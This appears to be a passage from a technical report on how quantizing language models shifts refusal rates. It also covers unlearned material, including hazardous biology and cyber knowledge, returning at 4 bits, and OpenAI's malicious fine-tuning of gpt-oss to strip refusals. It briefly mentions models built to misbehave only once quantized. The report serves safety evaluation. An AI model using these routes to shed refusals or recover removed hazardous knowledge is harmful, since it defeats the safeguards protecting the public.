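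In tests of other kinds of decision, quantization was also more likely to change answers the original model was unsure of. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), questions on which the original model was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test for one model, but 90% of the answers that changed at Q4_K_M and 98% at FP8. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found uncertain answers 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. None of these tests measured refusal, but *QuantiBias* (2026) applies the idea to refusal, on the reasoning that training makes models refuse overtly harmful requests by a wide margin.

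This account fits much of the evidence on refusal. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused nearly everything at 16 bits, presumably with wide margins, and hardly changed when compressed. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 63% and changed the most. The exception in Prasad and Pal's results was also their weakest model. Margins could also explain why Kharinaev and colleagues found that AWQ caused larger losses on harder prompts. AdvBench consists of blunt requests, so an audit that relies on it mainly tests the refusals that compression is least likely to remove. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests and none of the exploit-development tasks. A compressed copy of such a model would be most likely to differ on requests between those extremes.

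Random noise cannot explain all of the lost refusals, though. In the formula, a refusal with any positive margin has less than a 50% chance of flipping, however large σ is. Noise alone should therefore remove fewer than half of a model's refusals, and could never lower the refusal rate by more than 50 points. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 and 68 points, and the GPTQ build of Phi-2 lost 55. Some builds exceeded the limit even by the stricter count, with the largest judge-scored changes at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. SmolLM2-135M had few refusals to lose, but at 4 bits it lost more than 80% of them. In these builds, compression must have systematically pushed answers away from refusal. Kaya tested this distinction between noise and a systematic push by comparing 4-bit builds with copies whose weights had been disturbed by a matched amount.

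### Evidence on larger models

The models in these audits are small. Abbas and colleagues tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the two models in the early version of Kharinaev and colleagues' paper have 7 and 8 billion. Kadadekar tested models of up to about 7 billion and warns against applying the results even to models of 13 billion. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in these audits.

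Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less refusal when compressed. Within the Llama 3.2 family, the 3-billion-parameter model lost about 21 points of refusal under GPTQ, while the 1-billion-parameter model lost 68. Liu and colleagues' reasoning tests showed that larger models also tend to keep more of their capability at 4 bits. That doesn't establish that they keep their refusals too, because capability failed as a substitute for a refusal test in the small models.

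*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, covers the widest range of model sizes, but it audits rounding of the KV cache instead of the weights. The audit tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so the usual quality check would have found almost nothing wrong. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by as much as four bits between model families, and no setting was safe for all of them. A host can round the cache without changing the model file, so a matching file hash doesn't rule out this kind of loss.

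How weight compression affects refusal in models the size of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 is still mostly guesswork. Testing this would be expensive for an individual but not for an organization that already hosts the weights. CAISI, for example, could extend the paired test suggested earlier to a 4-bit build of GLM-5.2 and have people label a sample of the answers that changed.

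## A controlled test of 4-bit rounding and refusal

The conflicting audits compared compressed builds with their originals, so they could show that refusal had changed but not why. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly. If any change of that size weakens refusal, the damage would depend mainly on the number of bits, and evaluators could learn a lot about other 4-bit builds by testing one. If the damage instead depends on which weights a build rounds up and which it rounds down, two 4-bit builds of the same model could behave quite differently. In November 2026, Kaya tested these explanations by copying models and shifting the copies' weights as far as rounding would, but in other patterns.

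*QuantiBias* describes rounding as a "semantically empty" disturbance whose size depends on the bit width. Removing a bit doubles the step between available values, so errors are about 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already compared rounding with artificial noise of equal size, but measured general performance, not refusal. The shape of the noise hardly mattered, but noise that fell mainly on the smallest values almost destroyed the models' performance, so even for general performance the size of a disturbance did not determine its effect.

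### How the comparison worked

Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, on an Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. The runs took about 108 hours. The default 4-bit builds used plain rounding in groups of 64, at 4.50 bits per weight. Kaya wrote down each main test before collecting its data, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

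In the "forced start" condition, the test software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18.0% of the requests after a forced start, compared with 1.6% when it wrote its own opening. The higher baseline left room to measure a decrease in compliance as well as an increase. In the "free start" condition, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts from a public collection.

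Both versions of a model received every prompt, always chose the most likely next token, and stopped after 128 tokens. Another language model then judged whether each reply complied. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical replies, so any difference between the two versions' replies came from the weights or the software.

The 8-bit builds provided a baseline for harmless change. They reworded most replies, and the judge's label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. But changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the overall rate did not shift significantly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which found that compressed models could match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. The share of labels that changed, or churn, was higher at 4 bits: 18.0% for Qwen2.5-3B,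 18.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 8.0% for Qwen3-4B. Hua and colleagues found a wider gap in tests of social bias, with four to six times as many changes at 4 bits as at 8.

Random sampling alone can cause high churn, so high churn is not by itself a sign of damage. When Kaya switched on random sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed only slightly more often, on 18.1% and 19.4% respectively. Most people run chat models with sampling on, so they already see about this much variation between tries. A shift in the overall rate is more serious, because it changes how often harmful answers appear across many requests.

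### Two shifts in opposite directions

After a forced start, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Of the 562 prompts, 68 changed from non-compliance to compliance and 33 changed the other way, a net increase of 6.2 percentage points (95% range 2.8 to 9.8). Without a forced start, compliance rose from 1.6% to 4.3%.

The forced-start shift was much higher when measured with human labels, at 19.4 points. Abbas and colleagues had recommended labelling the changed replies at both precisions to check whether compression alters a judge's errors, and Kaya did so. Kaya labelled both replies to all 101 prompts on which the judge's verdicts differed, without knowing which build had produced each reply. The sample also included 25 of the 68 prompts on which the judge had rated both replies harmful, and 25 of the 393 on which it had rated neither harmful.

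The weighting makes the result sensitive to a few labels. Each of those last 25 prompts represents about 16 prompts (393/25), so the estimate moves by 2.8 points for each one where the human label differs between the two replies. A net five such prompts would account for the whole gap between the judge's figure and the human one. Cut-off replies also contributed to the gap, because the judge's labels differed from the human ones on replies that stopped midway through complying. One person, Kaya, did all the labelling. A separate safety classifier recorded a shift of 11.0 points, so Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant by all three measures, but the size of the change is uncertain.

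Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. On the 400 jailbreak prompts, its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The 4-bit build stopped complying on 54 prompts and started complying on 13, and the other 333 labels stayed the same:

shift = (13 − 54) / 400 = −41/400 = −10.25 points

Churn on these prompts was (54 + 13)/400, or 16.75%. A split as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Two separate samples of 400 prompts would have given weaker evidence, because differences between the prompts would add noise.

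The 4-bit build complied with fewer harmful prompts, but it had not become better at recognizing harm. It apparently refused more prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, whether or not they were harmful. When Kaya gave it 210 harmless requests in that style, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while the rate on plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The comparison on jailbreak-style requests was not part of the registered plan, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for the other comparisons Kaya made.

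On 200 development prompts, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often, but the final tests on new prompts showed no significant shift. Llama's shift also shrank, from 14.5 points on the development prompts to about 10.3 on the new ones. An evaluator who tries several builds and reports the largest change will usually overstate it unless they measure it again on new prompts.

The Qwen2.5 and Llama results come from different prompts, so their opposite signs could reflect the tests rather than the models. Kaya's results on SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that models should refuse, make this less likely. All three models answered the same questions with a free start. At 4 bits, compliance fell by 5.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B and rose by 3.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.8 for Qwen3-4B.

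### Disturbances of the same size

Let W be the original weights and E the error that rounding adds to them. Kaya made builds of the form

W + aE

for several values of a. With a = 1 this is the real 4-bit build. With a = −1 it is a mirror image, in which every weight moves just as far in the opposite direction. Half and double doses have a = ½ and a = 2. The weight of 0.137 from the first section, which one 4-bit format rounds to 0.15, has an error of 0.013. It becomes 0.124 in the mirror build, 0.1435 at half dose and 0.163 at double dose.

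Two other kinds of control kept the size of the rounding errors but removed their pattern. Three shuffled builds rearranged the errors within each group of 64 weights, so each group had the same errors on different weights. Three Gaussian builds replaced the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of weights changed by the same total amount as under 4-bit rounding.

All of the controls were 16-bit files, so a 4-bit file format could not have caused their shifts. As a check, Kaya also stored W + E at 16 bits, and this copy closely reproduced both shifts. A first attempt with only 150 prompts was too noisy to show whether the copy matched the 4-bit build. In that attempt, the 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 0.7 points and the real 4-bit build by 4.7.

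Likelihood loss in the table is the drop in the log-probability that a build assigns to the original's own harmless replies, per token.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: change in compliance, points | Likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: change in compliance, points | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Same errors, stored at 16 bits | +4.8 | 0.144 | −10.7 | 0.038 |
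| Mirror image | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155 to 0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138 to 0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Half dose | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The size of the disturbance alone does not explain the real build's change. If it did, the mirror, shuffled and Gaussian builds would have moved in the same direction as the real one. Instead, each mirror build moved in the opposite direction, and the six random builds averaged close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B).

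A linear approximation accounts for most of this. Suppose that g records how much the compliance rate changes when each weight increases slightly. For a small disturbance, the shift is then roughly

shift ≈ a · (g · E)

where g · E multiplies each weight's error by its sensitivity and adds up the results. For random errors, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so many random builds average out to zero. A real build has one fixed E, and therefore one fixed sum, whose sign reverses in the mirror image and whose size grows with the dose. The measured shifts rose with the dose at close to a constant rate, by 4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B.

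On this account, rounding errors need not be more dangerous than other errors of the same size. Any fixed pattern of errors has its own effect. One Gaussian build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and one shuffled build complied 7.3 points less often. Chance would not readily explain either change.

The case is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. The part of a shift that reverses with the sign of the error is half the difference between the real and mirror builds, or (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points for Llama. The remaining −3.3 points did not reverse, and may reflect the model generally refusing more when disturbed. The three shuffled builds also suggest this, since they averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. Neither mirror build by itself differed significantly from the original, though each clearly differed from the real 4-bit build. Six random builds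 give only a rough idea of how unusual a 10-point shift is.

### Why likelihood and bits per weight missed the shifts

People who publish compressed models often check them with perplexity, which rises as likelihood falls. Kaya's half-dose build of Llama-3.2-3B would probably have passed, since its likelihood loss of 0.005 raises perplexity by about 0.5%, but it complied 5.8 points less often on the jailbreak prompts. Ranking the real builds by likelihood loss was also misleading. Llama-3.2-3B lost about a quarter as much likelihood as Qwen2.5-3B but had the largest free-start shift of the three models. A likelihood check does catch severe failures. Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B that lost 9.3 units per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000.

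Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, offer an explanation from 69 compressed builds of two larger models. They write a build's score as

score of build = score of original + v · (2f − 1) / N

where N is the number of prompts, v is the number whose outcome changed, and f is the share of those changes that raised the score. For Llama's compliance, v is 67 and f is 13/67, which again gives −41/400. Measures of how far a build's word probabilities have moved from the original's tracked v well, but said little about f. Among builds close to the original in quality, such measures had no detectable relationship with benchmark scores. Nikolić and colleagues tested programming, mathematics and similar tasks, not refusal, but the formula applies to any test with two outcomes.

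Bits per weight didn't explain the shifts any better. AWQ builds at the default 4.50 bits reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). The Q4_K_M builds, at 5.00 bits, shifted neither model significantly. The extra half bit can't explain this for Qwen, because a plainly rounded build with groups of 32 also used 5.00 bits and still shifted by 4.1 points. The Q4_K_M builds still changed 15.8% of labels for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama, but with no clear net direction. In tests on models that score answers, *The Vulnerability Window* likewise reports that plain 4-bit rounding changed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many decisions as NF4 on the same model.

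The similarity between a build's rounding errors and those of a build known to shift only partly predicted its behavior. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of errors point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Kaya found a typical value of 0.32 between the GPTQ errors in Llama-3.2-3B and those from plain rounding, and the GPTQ build shifted in the same direction as the plain-rounding build, by about half as much. For the MXFP4 errors the value was only 0.07, so under the linear account that build's shift should have been nearly independent. Yet the MXFP4 build complied 11.0 points less often on the development prompts. That could be a coincidence, or further evidence that Llama tends to refuse more under many kinds of rounding.

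Measuring a model's internal state did not reliably predict its compliance either. Kaya measured each model's state along the direction associated with refusal. The real builds shifted it as their behaviour would suggest, and the mirror builds shifted it back. But one Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted it nearly as far as the real build did without becoming significantly more compliant.

### Testing a build against its original

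The result of a refusal test therefore applies only to the build tested, since "4-bit" covers too many different builds. Even builds made with the same method can differ. Refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B, whereas Kaya's AWQ build of that model hardly changed and the GPTQ build refused more often. The two audits used different prompts and different ways of detecting refusal, which may explain part of the contradiction. But AWQ and GPTQ builds also depend on the sample text used to make them. In capability tests in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), drawing a different sample from the same source reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

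Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build changed a rate significantly after correction for the number of tests. A model with 3 billion parameters takes roughly 3.2 gigabytes at 8 bits, compared with 1.7 at 4 bits. In one borderline result, Llama-3.2-3B's Q8_0 build complied 2.8 points less often, with a p-value of 0.027 before the correction and 0.11 after it.

The recommendation covers only weights. The 8-bit method that shifted SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate in Abbas and colleagues' tests also rounded activations. Rounding the KV cache to 8 bits can be much worse. When Xu and colleagues used vLLM with one FP8 cache format, a Qwen model complied with 30.3% of the requests it had previously refused. A second FP8 format, with finer steps, reduced this to 7.1%. A user who combines 8-bit weights with a compressed cache could therefore see a drop in refusals that Kaya's tests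 would not have detected.

Kaya advises testing each 4-bit build against its original. Both should run in the same engine. In tests on models that pick from fixed options, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found that changing the engine altered up to 0.67% of decisions at 16 bits, while 8-bit Q8_0 rounding altered about 1%. Running the two builds in different engines would therefore mix the effect of rounding with an engine effect of similar size. The test should also include harmless prompts. Without them, an evaluator would have mistaken the Llama build's extra refusals for better safety.

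The number of prompts depends on churn. To show that two builds differ by less than a margin m, Singh gives the requirement as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √p / m)²

where p is the share of prompts whose outcome changes. The constants allow a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the builds as equivalent and give an 80% chance of success if they truly have the same rate. With 18% churn and a margin of 2 points, the evaluator needs 2,783 prompts. A 5-point margin needs 446. By the same formula, Kaya's 562 forced-start prompts suit a margin of about 3.3 points when 10% of labels change, so smaller shifts at 8 bits could have escaped notice. Singh found no margin declared in advance in any of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original.

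Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and none trained at 4 bits, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, so the numbers should not be applied to large models or to other kinds of build. The Q4_K_M builds used no sample text, but some community builds do, so the reassuring Q4_K_M result may not apply to a popular file with the same label. Many replies reached the 128-token limit, and Kaya checked longer ones, of up to 384 tokens, on only 150 prompts per test. The main tests used no random sampling, though Prasad and Pal found that sampling was the larger source of instability in vulnerable models. An evaluator can avoid this gap by running the final comparison with the settings that users will have.

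## Unlearned knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of a copyrighted book, someone's private data or the details of making a weapon. Training a model to refuse, by contrast, leaves its knowledge in place. The cleanest way to unlearn would be to retrain the model without the material, but that costs too much for a large model, so developers adjust the existing weights instead. They may then claim that the model can no longer do a particular task.

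A test at full precision can miss unlearned knowledge, because a 4-bit copy of the model may recall far more of it than the version its developer tested. Full precision seems like the strictest test because compression usually leaves ordinary capability unchanged or lowers it.

### Novels and news articles

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. One had learned BBC news articles and the other the Harry Potter novels. Both models came from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that also supplies a matching model trained without the material to show how an ideal unlearned model would score.

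The six unlearning methods build on two ideas. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, making the correct next word of the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same, but its push weakens as the text becomes unlikely. Either can ruin a model, so four of the six methods minimize a sum of two losses:

L_forget + α · L_retain

The second loss, weighted by α, preserves the model's behavior on text it should retain. It either trains the model further on that text or penalizes it for departing from the original model's predictions there.

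In one test, the model reads the opening of a passage from the novels and continues it. The score measures how closely its wording matches the book, up to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
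| NPO with further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the first unlearned model reproduces the novels no better than a model never trained on them, but at 4 bits it reproduces them nearly as well as the compressed original. (Another table in the paper gives the unlearned model's full-precision score as 23.8, without explaining the difference.) Unlearning by gradient ascent alone lasts through compression only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

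For the four methods with a second loss, Zhang and colleagues report that the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. They give no average for 8 bits. Comparing each model with the original at the same precision, and averaging their published scores for reciting text and answering questions about it, gives about 23% at full precision, 25% at 8 bits and 86% at 4 bits. The reported 83% therefore seems to be relative to the original model at 4 bits. Relative to the full-precision original, the 4-bit figure is about 62%.

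The choice of 4-bit method hardly mattered here, although it mattered a lot for refusal. On the news articles, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the prediction penalty scored 33.8 under plain rounding, 33.7 under AWQ and 33.2 under GPTQ. Besides reversing the forgetting, compression undid most of the damage that unlearning had done to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Its score on the news it was meant to retain rose from 23.1 at full precision to 45.8 at 4 bits, close to the compressed original's 48.2.

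In another test, one model had learned to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about famous people. It scored 25.7 on these questions at full precision and 47.3 at 4 bits, compared with 76.4 for the original model.

### When rounding cancels an edit

In the first section, a step of 0.05 rounded a weight of 0.137 to 0.15. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.141, it still rounds to 0.15, so the compressed model loses the edit. If this happens to almost every weight, compressing the unlearned model produces nearly the same file as compressing the original.

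At 8 bits, the step for the same group of weights is 0.4/128, or 0.003125. The original weight becomes 0.1375 and the edited one 0.140625, so the edit survives.

Unlearning edits are small because developers want to protect the rest of the model. The learning rate controls the size of each update. MUSE uses a peak rate of 0.00001, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B at 0.0003. *QUAIL* (2026) confirms the failure on news, books and misinformation from Twitter, and reports that more than 99.9% of weights kept the same 4-bit value after standard unlearning. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that average edits were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 values.

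However, an edit smaller than the step can still survive rounding. A weight that moves from 0.123 to 0.127 crosses the boundary at 0.125, so its rounded value jumps from 0.10 to 0.15. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an edit of 0.004 has an 8% chance of crossing one (0.004/0.05). Edits 47 to 828 times smaller than the step would cross about 2% to 0.1% of the time, which is consistent with the overlap in *QUAIL*. The few weights that cross move much further than the developer intended, so some forgetting may survive in a scattered form.

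Unlearned knowledge is therefore more likely to return at 4 bits than at 8, and when the unlearning edits are small and spread over the whole network rather than large or concentrated in a few layers.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also confirms the failure on MUSE but proposes a different explanation, that forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight values and rounding noise pushes the model out of it. Kaya's controls could help separate the two explanations. Random noise of the same size as the rounding errors would not systematically cancel an edit, so if it also brought the knowledge back, the cancellation account would be incomplete. The recovery of ordinary knowledge in Zhang and colleagues' tests favours cancellation, since noise alone would be unlikely to repair a damaged model.

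### Larger edits and their cost

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a learning rate ten times higher but updates only the parts of the network most responsible for the unwanted text. Applied to gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit score for reciting the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. It also cut the score for related knowledge that the model should have kept, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, the model's score on a general trivia test dropped from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as highly sensitive to the settings.

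SURE was also better at stopping models from reciting the novels than at removing their knowledge of them. For NPO with the prediction penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit recitation score from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score on questions about the novels rose from 34.2 to 36.9, about the same as the compressed original model's 36.8.

Later repairs often concentrate the unlearning changes in part of the model. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On the novels, this kept forgetting strong at 4 bits and, for one method, raised the score for retained knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the knowledge partly returned. One memorization score rose by 9.43 points at 4 bits to 28.80,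 still below the 35.35 of a compressed model trained without the material.

Sadhu and colleagues' repair enlarges every edit that is too small to survive rounding. In the example, the weight of 0.137 would move by a full step to 0.187, which rounds to 0.20 instead of 0.15. The enlarged edits are guaranteed to survive only at the spacing the developer planned for. At 3 bits the step would be 0.10, and an edit of 0.05 would survive only about half the time. The repaired model also kept a good deal of the knowledge, even at full precision. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 76.3% to 43.0% at full precision and 39.0% at 4 bits, while guessing would give 25%.

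### Evidence on hazardous knowledge

Novels and news articles are convenient test material because researchers can train a second model without them. This is hard to do for biology or hacking knowledge, which is scattered across the web. Researchers instead use *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of four-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In a check of the benchmark, two models scored about as well on 122 especially sensitive, unpublished biology questions as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports WMDP as a measure of recall, though someone who can pick the right answer may still be unable to carry out an attack.

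The evidence that unlearned knowledge returns at 4 bits is much weaker. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) applied RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of a topic, to Llama-3 8B. The model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 58% to 29% and did not recover after 4-bit quantization (27% with GPTQ, 29% with AWQ). Zhang and colleagues object that this study overlooked the need to preserve general ability. The objection applies to some of the methods tested, but not to RMU, which lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test only from 62% to 57%.

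RMU did fail in Zhang and colleagues' test on the novels, where the recitation score rose from 14.2 to 50.5 after quantization. But their version of RMU had already badly damaged the full-precision model, which scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The difference between the two results may therefore be due to tuning as much as subject matter. *KUDA* (2026), which edits one type of weight matrix in a few layers, reports no evident return of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits on either MUSE or WMDP.

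Sadhu and colleagues provide the best evidence that hazardous knowledge can return. They compared six existing unlearning methods on two 8-billion-parameter models in three subjects. In 32 of the 36 comparisons, accuracy at 4 bits changed by less than 4 percentage points. These results do not support their broader claim that forgotten knowledge returned under every gradient-based method. The gains of 6 to 7 points reported in their text also do not match their main table.

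One of the exceptions is a method that lowered Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on the cyber questions from 53.7% to 33.3% while reducing its general knowledge score only from 74.1% to 71.5%. At 4 bits, accuracy on the cyber questions rose to 44.3%, recovering more than half of the loss. With another method, accuracy on the same questions rose by 13.3 points at 4 bits. Most of the published scores are consistent with a test of 300 questions. On a test of that size, a gain of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, but gains of 11 and 13 points are harder to attribute to chance.

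None of these hazardous-knowledge tests used a model close to the size of Kimi K3. Sadhu and colleagues' analysis implies that edits to individual weights shrink as models grow, which would make the failure more likely in larger models, but they did not verify this beyond 8 billion parameters. The return of unlearned knowledge in large models is therefore only an extrapolation, and the direct demonstrations come from small models, mostly on books and news.

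### Testing a claim of removal

A developer who claims to have removed a capability should test compressed copies of the model, even if compression lowers every ordinary benchmark score. Someone who downloads a 4-bit build to save memory could recover the unlearned knowledge by accident.

The change in score between 16 and 4 bits can understate what came back, since compression also weakens the original. On the news articles, the recitation score of one unlearned model rose from 14.1 to 33.8, which looks reassuring next to the full-precision original's 58.4. But the compressed original scored only 34.2. A better measure compares models at the same precision:

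R = (U − N) / (O − N)

U is the unlearned model's score, O the original's, and N the score of a model without the knowledge, or the score from guessing on a multiple-choice test. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the scores on the novels give

- full precision: (13.0 − 14.3) / (99.8 − 14.3) = −1.5%
- 4 bits: (75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6) = 86%

The first result would support a claim that the model can no longer recite the books, and the second refutes it.

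Evaluators should test more than one 4-bit format. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between three quantization methods, but they did not test GGUF builds such as Q4_K_M, and a repair designed for the spacing of one format's quantization levels may fail under another. Comparing the full-precision and quantized versions of a model is also useful beyond unlearning, because Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can build a model to look safe at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

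Passing an unlearning test at 4 bits would not prove that the knowledge is gone. Further training may restore it, and sometimes a prompt is enough. *KUDA* reports that on MUSE, telling an RMU-treated model which key words to focus on raised its accuracy on the forgotten material above that of a model never trained on that material.

The developer of a model released at 4 bits has to check whether the unlearning holds after the final quantization, and the order of quantization and unlearning can affect the result. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied 4-bit GPTQ, unlearned with RMU, and then compressed the model again, its accuracy on WMDP was 45%, compared with 27% when they unlearned first. With AWQ, the order made almost no difference.

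## Worst-case tests of gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

Compression can accidentally bring back unlearned knowledge. An adversary can also retrain the weights, so an evaluator who wants to know the most harm a model could do has to retrain them too. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that measured its hacking ability and how cheaply someone could remove its refusals.

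### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as harmful as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

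OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The researchers played the attacker themselves, with the same training software they use for OpenAI's reasoning models. In the notation of the first section, they searched part of A(B) for a large budget B.

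The training aimed to stop the model refusing and to make it more skilled in biology and cybersecurity. The training against refusals produced a copy that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general benchmarks. In biology, the researchers wanted a model that could help someone plan laboratory work and find out why an experiment had failed. In cybersecurity, they wanted one that could break into systems without human help, and had it practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

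The tests used OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, as their standard. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed its closed model o3 below High in both areas, so a tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below High too. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that does not refuse. The other comparison models were the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

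| Biology test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
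| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly higher |

On the long-answer test, the released version scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned copy did better than the expert baseline. This difference shows why Wallace and colleagues distrusted tests of the released version.

On four other biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. "Below o3" therefore fairly summarizes OpenAI's own tests, but slightly understates the tuned model's performance across all the biology evidence.

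The hacking results were less alarming. Training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored above o3. On five simulated networks, all the models failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways to improve the results, and none added more than four percentage points.

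An attacker could keep trying after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the curve of successes against attempts that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live network would probably attract attention.

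The study's description of its training and testing gives the reasoning effort (the highest setting) and the tools, but not the numerical precision at which the tuned models ran. The researchers also started from a near-final checkpoint, whereas an outside attacker would start from the published 4-bit files. Wallace and colleagues say the checkpoint and the final model have similar capabilities. Losing a point or two to rounding would not change conclusions this coarse. But if the tuned copies ran at 16 bits, the study did not measure how much of the added biology skill survives compression to the format most people download.

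### GLM-5.3's exploits and the price of removing its refusals

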